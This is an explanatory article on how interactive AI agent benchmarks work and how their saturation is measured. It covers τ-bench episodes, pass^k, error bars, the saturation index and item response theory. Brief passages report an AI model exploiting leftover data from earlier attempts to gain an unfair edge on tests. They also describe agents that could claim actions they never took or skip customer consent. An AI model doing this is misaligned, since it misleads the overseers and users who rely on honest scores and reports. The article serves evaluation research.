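# Benchmark saturation and the revision of interactive AI evaluations

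## How interactive benchmarks work and what their scores are for

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems and track progress. Many older benchmarks for language models are lists of questions with known answers. An interactive benchmark instead puts the system in an environment that responds to its actions. The system acts over several steps, and a grader judges the outcome or the system's conduct. Benchmarks of both kinds become saturated, which means that the best systems all score near the top and the scores no longer distinguish them. Maintainers then have to correct the benchmark, write new tasks or retire it. Because an interactive benchmark has more components than a list of questions, its scores can stop changing for more reasons.

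*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as interactive if what the system does affects what it meets next, and if that dependence matters for the judgment. This excludes a dialogue whose prompts are all fixed in advance, however many turns it has, but can include a short task if the result of one action changes what follows. In one test from *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model reads a short, paradoxical story and has twenty rounds in which to ask yes-or-no questions or propose the hidden explanation. None of the six models tested solved any of the 46 puzzles from the story alone, but the best model solved 30.4% when it could ask questions.

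### The parts

Most interactive benchmarks test agents, which are AI models combined with software that lets them take actions. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has a typical structure, tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 at an airline.

A task in τ-bench consists of an instruction for the customer and an answer key, which lists the changes to the company's records that a correct agent would make. The agent sees neither. The environment is the company's records, which for the airline are databases of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can read or change them only through tools, which are small programs it can call. Six of the airline's thirteen tools change the records, and the others look things up, do arithmetic or hand the customer over to a human. The agent also receives a policy document. The tools enforce some of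 its rules, but the agent has to apply others itself, such as how many bags a customer may check for free.

The customer is a simulated user, a language model that plays the person the agent must deal with. It receives the instruction and the agent's messages, but not the agent's tool calls. The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory, step limits and retry rules that turn the model being tested into an agent. The τ-bench harness puts the policy into the model's prompt and allows at most 30 actions per task. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the "agent harness" and uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that launches the runs, records them and adds up the grades. Any score measures the model and its harness together. The grader can be code, another model or a person, and in τ-bench it is code.

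Some interactive benchmarks work without a simulated user. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives the agent a reported bug in a real software project, and the grader runs the project's tests on the agent's fix.

### One airline episode

Yao and colleagues print one airline task in full, along with a successful run by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The simulated user plays Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy and not before 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop, and she wants the cheapest option. She has three bags and does not want insurance. She would like to pay with two travel certificates, but if the airline takes only one, she wants to use the larger and put the rest on her card ending in 7447. She is supposed to give only the information the agent asks for.

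The customer asks for help with a flight from New York to Seattle. The agent asks for her user ID and then for the details of the trip, and looks up her profile, which shows gold membership, certificates for $100 and $250, and two credit cards. It searches for direct flights and finds two, leaving at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. The customer mentions that she will not leave before 11 only after the agent has offered her both. The agent searches again and finds four routes through Atlanta. Two leave late enough, one at 7 p.m. for $255 in total and one at 6 p.m. for $261.

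She chooses the cheaper option and asks to use both certificates. The policy allows only one per booking, so the agent proposes the $250 certificate plus $5 on the card, waits for her agreement and calls the booking tool. It enters three bags at no charge, the free allowance for gold members in economy. The simulated user then sends a stop signal, and the episode ends.

The grader compares the database as the agent left it with the database that the one booking in the answer key would have produced. Here the two match, so the run scores 1. There is no partial credit, so the run would have scored 0 if the agent had booked the 6 p.m. flight or recorded one of the bags as paid. An agent that writes "your flight has been booked" without making the reservation also scores 0. In some tasks the customer also needs to be told a particular fact, such as the size of a refund. The grader then searches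 the agent's messages for that fact, and the run has to pass both checks.

This method depends on each task having exactly one correct final state. The τ-bench team therefore drafted each customer instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and revised the wording until they were certain it was unambiguous. Later audits still found faulty tasks. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can score 1 even if it breaks the policy by changing the records without first getting the customer's explicit consent.

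### What changes from a question-and-answer test

In a question-and-answer test, the prompt contains everything the system receives, and the grader compares a single reply with an answer key. If a score looks wrong, the fault is probably in the question, the key or the comparison.

Mia Li's agent could have asked about departure times at the start, or searched the one-stop flights first, and still have made the same booking. Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. Xuan and colleagues point out that two runs can reach the same final state with very different risks along the way, and a grader that checks only the end scores them the same. This matters less for a flight booking, where the final record covers most of what the customer cares about, than for tasks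 where an agent can do damage and then clean it up.

The same agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this by running three models, in two harnesses and at two settings each, ten times over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst scores from ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero did not remove the variation, because the hardware and software that serve the model also introduce small differences. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text, which then leads to different strategies. A gain of two or three points from a single run, which is the size many papers report, may therefore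 be due to chance.

Every part of an interactive benchmark can introduce errors. Data left in the environment by one attempt can help the next. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the history of code changes from earlier attempts. The simulated user can leak information, invent facts or stop too early, so *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the user separately from the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that simulates the user moved an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks by up to 9 points.

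*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct check on simulated users, in which 451 people played the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models in the customer's role, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers were more polite and forthcoming than the people, and they were rarely brief. Short turns made up 29% of the people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. Mia Li shows the same habit when she is asked five things at once and answers with a numbered list of five items.

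Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants judged 70.6% of the runs the grader had marked as failures to be successes, and a third of the runs it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. This is a large disagreement about success, which the score is supposed to measure, but it does not show that the grader was wrong in each case, since the participants were playing a role and some of the tasks had known faults.

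### Pass rate and pass^k

The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. With one attempt per task, it is the share of tasks solved, and papers usually label it pass@1. The pass rate doesn't show whether an agent is dependable, so Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks.

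If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task, its pass rate on that task is 75%. The four attempts form six pairs, and both attempts succeeded in three of those pairs, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k for one task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Two agents with the same pass rate can differ widely on this measure. If one agent always solves half the tasks in a set and never solves the rest, and another solves each task half the time, both have a pass rate of 50%. The first agent's pass^3 is also 50%, but the second's is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was a little under 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8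 would have been about 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises as k increases, while pass^k falls. One coding agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had a pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A programmer who can test several proposed repairs and keep the one that works may care most about pass@k, while pass^k is more useful to an airline, whose customers each get one conversation.

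### How precise a score is

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its builders might have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. For a score of 50% on 50 tasks, the size of τ-bench's airline set:

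√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = √0.005 ≈ 0.07, or about 7 percentage points.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so this score is compatible with a true pass rate from about 36% to 64%. Ten times as many tasks would reduce the standard error to about 2 points.

Repeating the runs helps only up to a point, because it averages out the agent's own variation but not the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, where the agent's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, unlimited repetition removes two-thirds of the variance. On 50 tasks, that would cut the standard error from 7 points to about 4, and reducing it further would require more tasks.

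The formula is an approximation, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, warn against using it with fewer than a few hundred tasks. It fails most plainly when pass rates are near 0% or 100%. An agent that passes 50 tasks out of 50 gets a standard error of zero, as if its true pass rate were certain to be 100%. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from about 93% to 100%. Benchmarks close to saturation often have high scores on small task sets, so the choice of formula matters most for them.

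Error bars do not account for contamination, which is a model's exposure during training to a benchmark's tasks or solutions, for instance through copies on the web. Contamination can raise a score without any gain in ability. A common safeguard is a private test set, whose tasks the benchmark's owners keep unpublished so that they are less likely to end up in training data.

### Who uses the scores

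Developers use the scores while they build. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, from regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it did before and should stay near 100%. A saturated capability test can therefore be reused as a regression test. Buyers choose between models partly on published scores, and Bjarnason and colleagues note that a reported gain of 3% might be enough to justify a switch. Researchers use the scores to judge whether a new method works and how fast the field is moving.

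Scores also inform decisions about whether a model is safe to release, where an error in either direction can be serious. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a bug in a test can stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise manage, so the pass rate understates what the model can do. The pass rate alone also doesn't show how much more the model might achieve with better engineering around it. AISI increasingly analyses transcripts, the step-by-step records of the agent's actions, as well as counting the tasks it passed.

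## What saturation means and how it is measured

Researchers call a benchmark "saturated" when systems have matched people on it, when scores are close to a fixed maximum, or when it no longer separates the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter definition in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated if the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated.

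If five agents score between 61% and 63% on one set of tasks and between 97% and 98% on another, and neither spread is larger than the noise, neither set can rank them. A better agent could still score 75% on the first, stagnated set, which would then separate systems again, but the second, saturated set leaves it almost no room to improve. In their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended with a breakthrough in how models work. Retiring it during the plateau would have meant losing a useful test.

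A benchmark's attainable ceiling is the highest score a correct solver could get, given any faulty tasks, and it can be lower than 100%. If 10 tasks in a set of 100 reject every correct solution, a perfect agent scores 90%, and a group of agents at 88% or 89% has nearly saturated the set. Someone who doesn't know about the 10 faulty tasks will probably think the benchmark has stagnated.

Benchmarks also stop separating systems at the bottom of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. A new benchmark that is too hard for every current system therefore also produces ties, although this is not called saturation.

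### Human-level performance and mastery

Akhtar and colleagues do not use human performance as the threshold for saturation. Many benchmarks have no human baseline, and researchers have measured the existing ones inconsistently. A benchmark can also still distinguish between systems that outperform people, as when people average 70% and three systems score 75%, 85% and 95%. It can also stop distinguishing between the best systems before they reach human performance, as when they tie at 40% on tasks that most people can do.

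Mastery means that a system can reliably do what the benchmark is meant to measure. Saturation describes only the scores. It is consistent with mastery but not enough to establish it, because the tasks may cover only the easy part of the ability, or the systems may have seen the answers in training.

Saturation also depends on the systems being tested and the metric. A test on which the best models all score 98% may still distinguish between small models that run on a phone. Agents with the same pass rate can also differ on pass^k. At a 95% pass rate, an agent that always fails the same 5% of tasks has a pass^8 of 95%, while one with a 95% chance of passing each task has a pass^8 of about 66%.

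### The saturation index

To measure saturation from public leaderboards, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth systems with the gap that noise alone might produce. They begin with the standard error of a score s, between 0 and 1:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^α

This is the usual formula for a pass rate, except that an "effective" number of tasks, n_eff, replaces the real number, n. The exponent α ranges from 0, where the effective number is always 1 and the size of the test makes no difference, to 1, where every task counts in full. The default, α = 0.5, makes the effective number the square root of the real one, so 500 tasks count as about 22.

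The standard error of the difference between the top score, s₁, and the fifth score, s₅, combines the two errors:

SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised range, R, and the saturation index, S, follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth systems have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues treat the top systems as statistically alike when R is below 1.96, the conventional threshold at 95% confidence. They also use the index to sort benchmarks into five levels of saturation: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 or more).

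Take an invented benchmark with 500 tasks, a top score of 80% and a fifth score of 78%. At α = 0.5 the effective number of tasks is 22.4, and the calculation runs:

SE_Δ = √( (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 22.4 ) ≈ 0.122

R = 0.02 / 0.122 ≈ 0.16

S = exp(−0.16²) ≈ 0.97

The benchmark's saturation is very high. At α = 1 the scores are the same, but all 500 tasks count:

SE_Δ = √( (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 500 ) ≈ 0.026

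R = 0.02 / 0.026 ≈ 0.78

S = exp(−0.78²) ≈ 0.55

Now its saturation is moderate. Nothing about the benchmark or the systems has changed, only the exponent.

### How much depends on α

Akhtar and colleagues chose this default to keep the size of the test from dominating the result. A discount makes some statistical sense because tasks in a benchmark often resemble one another, and 500 similar tasks carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. But the right discount depends on how similar the tasks are, and taking the square root is a very large discount. With 500 tasks and a top score of 80%, the fifth system would have to trail by more than 26 points for R to reach 1.96, compared with a little over 5 points under the usual formula.

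Akhtar and colleagues report worked figures at α = 0.5 for five real benchmarks: MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems), LiveCodeBench (programming problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and LiveBench (a mixed set that its maintainers update regularly). The last column of the table shows the results of the same formula with α = 1.

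| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index at α = 0.5 | Index at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (borderline high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

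The change is large because raising α from 0.5 to 1 multiplies R² by the square root of the number of tasks, which is 50 for Humanity's Last Exam.

The sensitivity analysis in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found the same thing across all 60 benchmarks in its sample. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 left only 11 of them (18.3%) in the same category. A higher α can only lower the index, so the other 49 must have moved to a less saturated category. Fewer than half also stayed in the same category when the first system was compared with the third instead of the fifth.

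Akhtar and colleagues reply that the order of the benchmarks is stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two values of α, and that most benchmarks that change category move to a neighbouring one. The stable order makes the index reasonable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated. But three of their five worked cases move by two categories or more, and whether a benchmark is called "highly saturated" depends heavily on α.

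The categories also fit poorly with the paper's own test of statistical difference. The test's threshold, an R of 1.96, corresponds to an index of about 0.02, near the bottom of the "low" category. Throughout most of that category and everything above it, the first and fifth systems on a benchmark therefore fail the test. Akhtar and colleagues write that Humanity's Last Exam "retains strong discriminative power", but it is one of these benchmarks, with an R of only 1.23 at α = 0.5. They also describe the 6.7-point spread on TruthfulQA as larger than the evaluation uncertainty, although the standard error they print for it is 8.6 points. Under the usual formula, both benchmarks easily separate their first and fifth systems, so the paper's descriptions of them are probably right, and the numbers conflict with those descriptions because of the default α.

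The formula also has a bias that doesn't depend on α. It treats the two scores as independent, but the systems attempt the same tasks and tend to score low on the same ones. Comparing the systems task by task usually gives a smaller standard error. A leaderboard that publishes only total scores doesn't allow this comparison, which is one reason to publish results for each task.

### Closeness without a ceiling

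The definition of saturation has two conditions, but the index measures only one. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling instead of setting one independently. This puts the best system at the ceiling whether it scores 99% or 30%, so the second condition, closeness to the ceiling, is always met.

LiveBench has the highest index of the five benchmarks in the table, 0.99, but its best score was only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation rather than completion of the tasks. They had to look at the score to tell, because the index does not distinguish between the two.

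For a fixed gap, the index falls as scores approach 100%. With 500 tasks and α = 0.5, scores of 50% and 48% give an index of 0.98, while scores of 99% and 97% give 0.80. This is because pass rates near 100% vary less by chance, so a 2-point gap there is better evidence of a real difference. A high index therefore does not imply high scores. If five systems all scored 0%, the gap would be zero and the index would be 1, the highest possible value.

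*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) plotted the index against the best score for four types of benchmark. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks also had high indices, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering benchmarks with many ambiguous questions, showed the same pattern.

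Majumdar's explanation is that some tasks have a ceiling below 100% that no model can exceed. The argument starts from how much of the correct output the input determines. Writing X for the input and Y for the target output, Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. R* is unrelated to the normalised range R. A complete arithmetic problem fixes its answer, so R* is 1. A request for a moving poem leaves much of what makes a poem good unstated, so R* is lower. Part of the shortfall disappears if the model gets more information, such as a missing document, but the rest remains because it depends on readers' tastes.

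On this account, a writing benchmark where the best models tie at 80% could be truly saturated, because 80% is the highest score anyone can get. But the scores are equally consistent with stagnation, in which case better models will score higher. Majumdar infers the ceiling from the plateau, so the plateau isn't independent evidence for the ceiling. Plateaus can also be temporary, as the early one on ARC-AGI was. A better way to estimate a ceiling is to have experts attempt the tasks and to look for correct answers that the grader rejects.

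Anyone reporting saturation would therefore do better to give both how well the benchmark separates the top systems and how far the best score is from the attainable ceiling. When only the first is available, "tied at the top" is more accurate than "saturated".

### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues used the index to find out which properties of a benchmark are associated with saturation. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 technical reports and similar documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a usable leaderboard. They left out tests involving images or sound, then added some widely cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones, for a total of 60.

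A team of 23 researchers recorded the top five scores for each of the 60 benchmarks, along with 14 properties, including its age, its size, who wrote the tasks and whether the test data were public. Most of the benchmarks are lists of questions. The few interactive ones include SWE-bench, τ-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, so the results are more informative about question-and-answer tests than about agents. The scores also come from 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and individual benchmarks may rank differently now.

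Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more. This is the study's best-known result, but the count depends on α and could only be lower at α = 1. It also includes benchmarks that have merely stagnated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, describes the finding more carefully as compression among the top systems, which can happen below the nominal maximum and depends on the models tested.

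Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated by this measure, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression on all the properties together, age was one of the two most consistent predictors. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drives scores together over time, though they acknowledge that their data do not identify the cause. Older benchmarks have had more time to leak into training data, but they also tend to be easier because they were written for weaker models. The figure for recent benchmarks may matter more in practice, since it means that more than two in five had lost much of their power to separate the top models within two years.

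**Test-set size.** The other consistent predictor was test-set size, with larger test sets having lower indices. This is partly because the formula uses the number of tasks to calculate the index. If the invented benchmark with scores of 80% and 78% had 50,000 tasks instead of 500, its index at α = 0.5 would fall from 0.97 to 0.76 with no change in the scores. Using larger test sets is still good advice because more tasks make it possible to detect smaller differences, but that follows from sampling statistics, and a study of 60 leaderboards adds little to it. To learn whether large benchmarks stay useful for longer, researchers would have to compare the raw gaps between systems or follow the same benchmarks over time.

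Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference to saturation, and Akhtar and Reuel list private test sets first among the safeguards that do not prevent it. The evidence for this is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. (An earlier version of the paper counted eight as private and reached the same conclusion.) If two of the four were saturated, a 95% Wilson interval for the true rate would run from about 15% to 85%, so privacy could be very protective or useless. Private test sets are also mainly meant to prevent contamination. Systems that have learned to do the tasks without seeing the test data will saturate a private benchmark too, but its scores will be more believable than those of a public one.

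**Answer format and templates.** The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and the 31 with open-ended answers. Because these groups are similar in size and age, this is better evidence than the comparison of private and public sets, though it could still have missed a moderate effect. The 14 benchmarks built from templates, which repeat a sentence pattern with different details, also did not differ significantly from the other 46 (p = 0.10).

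**Languages, popularity and authorship.** English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but Akhtar and colleagues think this is mostly because they were older, by 16 months on average. After controlling for age, they found no significant association between the number of citations and the index. Benchmarks written by experts had lower indices than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This is the most promising evidence that a design choice can delay saturation, but it is uncertain because the groups were small and crowdsourced benchmarks were older overall.

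These comparisons all depend on public leaderboards. Akhtar and colleagues note that different leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different prompts or scoring rules, that many leaderboards are out of date, and that developers choose which scores to report. They also say that their error formula suits simple accuracy scores, and that measures such as pass@k or AI-judge ratings need their own formulas.

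### Testing systems in pairs

Another way to measure separation is to test each pair of systems directly. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and the share of pairs that differ significantly shows how finely a benchmark ranks the systems. This method does not require choosing α, and it uses the systems between first and fifth place, which the index leaves out.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) applies this method to the top ten agents on three leaderboards. None of the 45 pairs of agents differed significantly on either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.0. On OSWorld-Verified, where agents operate a desktop computer, two leading agents stood apart from the rest, but no agent differed significantly from its neighbour in the ranking. The paper argues that a ceiling did not cause the ties. If that is right, the ties count as stagnation as Akhtar and colleagues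 define it.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) makes a similar comparison for benchmarks in which coding agents keep a software project working as it changes. On two of these, SWE-Milestone and SlopCodeBench, the reported results were too close to separate any two of the top five models. On the paper's own benchmark, 26 of 45 pairs among ten models differed significantly, including every pair with the leader. This is a good result for a new benchmark, but it is hard to compare with zero out of 45 on SWE-bench Verified, because the top ten entries on a crowded leaderboard are likely to be close in ability and any benchmark will separate more pairs in a more varied group.

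Comparing every pair of ten systems takes 45 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would appear significant by chance even if all ten systems were equally good. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* uses the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. This makes false differences less likely but real ones harder to find.

Failing to find a difference also does not prove that two systems are equal. As *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) notes, the test may only have had too little statistical power. In the invented example with scores of 80% and 78% on 500 tasks, the usual formula gives a 95% interval for the difference from about −3 to +7 points. The two systems could be equally good, or the leader could be 7 points better, which many buyers would consider a large advantage. To show that the systems are practically equal, evaluators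 would have to choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points either way, and collect enough data for the whole interval to fit inside it. In this example, even a measured difference of zero would require more than 3,000 tasks, or a more precise task-by-task comparison.

Published results often lack the information needed for even the simpler test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found that another benchmark, SWE-Chain, reported no measure of variation. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results, so people have been judging the saturation of most benchmarks by eye.

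### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not bad in itself. If a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, scores that converge near its ceiling may mean the best systems have mastered the task, which was the field's goal. Maintainers can then reuse the benchmark as a regression test. It still gives useful information about smaller and cheaper models, and a buyer who needs only that ability can choose among the top systems by price or speed.

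This reading is most reliable when correct answers are easy to verify, scores are near 100%, and the tasks represent the whole ability, and less reliable when the benchmark has known faults. Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a faulty benchmark the worst case, because it leaves people falsely confident that they have settled a question about what AI can do.

MATH-500 meets some of these conditions. Its problems have definite answers, and the top five models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, leaving little room for improvement. But the study also lists contamination as a known issue with the benchmark. A model could reach 98% because it can solve competition problems of this kind, because many of these particular problems were in its training data, or for both reasons. The score alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, but testing the models on new problems of the same difficulty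 would. If they did equally well, the saturation of MATH-500 would be good evidence of mastery.

Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark score supports a claim about an ability only if someone has validated the benchmark for the system being tested. A test can be valid for one system and invalid for another with a different training history. A score of 95% may be strong evidence of general skill if a model's developers never trained it on anything like the test, but it is weaker evidence if they spent months tuning the model on similar questions. Schmon therefore treats saturation as evidence about whether the test still measures what it used to, as well as a signal to write harder questions. Schmon proposes publishing each benchmark with a short report that states what must be true of a system for its score to support the usual conclusion.

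## Why scores bunch together near the top

The saturation index and pairwise tests can show that the leading systems are tied, but not why. The cause matters because different causes need different remedies. Harder tasks help little if models memorise the new answers as they did the old ones, and hiding the answers doesn't help if the tasks are too easy.

### Easy tasks carry little information

Item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, relates a test-taker's chance of passing a task to its ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter version to results from 192 language models. It gives the chance of success as

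P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination controls how steeply the chance rises around that point.

A task's information measures how precisely its result locates θ. For a pass/fail result, it is the squared slope of P divided by the variance of the result, P(1 − P). The slope of this curve is aP(1 − P), so

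I = (aP(1 − P))² / (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up over tasks, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. When a = 1, a task that an agent passes half the time contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that it passes 95% of the time contributes 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A hundred of the easier tasks therefore contribute 4.75, the same as 19 of the harder ones.

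Scores near 100% vary less by chance, but the gap between two agents shrinks faster than this noise does. Suppose one agent's ability exceeds another's by half a unit of θ. On 100 tasks that the weaker agent passes 50% of the time, the stronger one passes 62%, so the gap is 12 points and the standard error of each score is about 5 points. On 100 tasks that the weaker agent passes 95% of the time, the stronger one passes 97%, so the gap and the standard error are both about 2 points.

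An average pass rate of 95% can provide even less information. If an agent is certain to pass 90 of 100 tasks and has an even chance on each of the other 10, its average is still 95%, but only those 10 tasks provide any information, for a total of 2.5.

SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed the 134 entries on its public leaderboard. The top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so any comparison among them depends on the other 164. The top two entries differ on 36 tasks. In the two-parameter model they fitted, the benchmark's total information was 278 for a median system but only 118 for one in the top ten.

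The tasks that no longer separate the leaders aren't badly designed, because they distinguish well between weak and strong agents. Across all 134 entries, their average discrimination was 2.52, compared with 1.82 for the 164 tasks that still separate the leaders. Most of the unsolved tasks aren't broken either. Before any of these agents existed, annotators estimated how long each task would take a person. They put 49% of the tasks that all ten agents solved at under 15 minutes, compared with 14% of those that none solved. Difficulty therefore explains much of the pattern, although flawed tests may explain some of the failures. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives flawed tests as one reason for dropping the benchmark.

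One response is to keep only tasks of medium difficulty. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests a filter that selects tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. If all tasks have equal discrimination, each task in that range provides at least 84% of the maximum information. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), this kind of filtering reduces the cost of testing agents while preserving the leaderboard. But the selected tasks suit only the agents whose pass rates were used to choose them, and next year's agents will find the same tasks easy.

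All this assumes that agents differ mainly in one ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) warns that this assumption needs checking. It failed for the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, where a single factor explained only 47% of the variation in models' abilities. Two agents with different strengths can get the same total score. But on SWE-bench Verified, the leaders mostly solve the same tasks. In a typical pair among the 16 best entries, the stronger agent solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, compared with the 77.4% expected if their successes were unrelated.

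The leaders may be tied because they are close in ability. By contrast, the 24 entries on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks, range from 0.2% to 52.6%. Liu and colleagues could tell the agents apart in 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs there, but in none of the 29 neighbouring pairs among the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified. Adding tasks helps when agents differ by several points. They calculate that detecting a gap of 0.2 points, or one task in 500, would take about 734,000 tasks per agent if the agents took separate sets. Testing both agents on the same tasks would reduce that number, but few buyers would care about so small a difference.

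### Pass/fail scoring hides differences

A program that runs just fast enough to pass a test usually gets the same score as one that runs ten times faster. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu argue that much of the apparent saturation of agent benchmarks comes from this kind of scoring. They re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and found two separate problems.

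On SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified, a few hundred passes and failures are too few to rank close competitors. Dong and colleagues sorted the top ten agents into tiers, or groups whose scores are too close to separate statistically. In September 2024, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified covered 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later they covered 3.6 points and formed one. The statistical test would usually detect a gap of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between neighbours was 1.4. Re-checking the agents' solutions with stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that were not tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise.

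Second, a pass mark caps the score. To study this, Dong and colleagues used five benchmarks whose published records contain more than passes and failures. ALE-Bench, for example, consists of 40 programming contests to find the best solution to an optimisation problem. Its official contest score separates the top ten models into three tiers. When they instead marked each run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but the pass mark did not record by how much.

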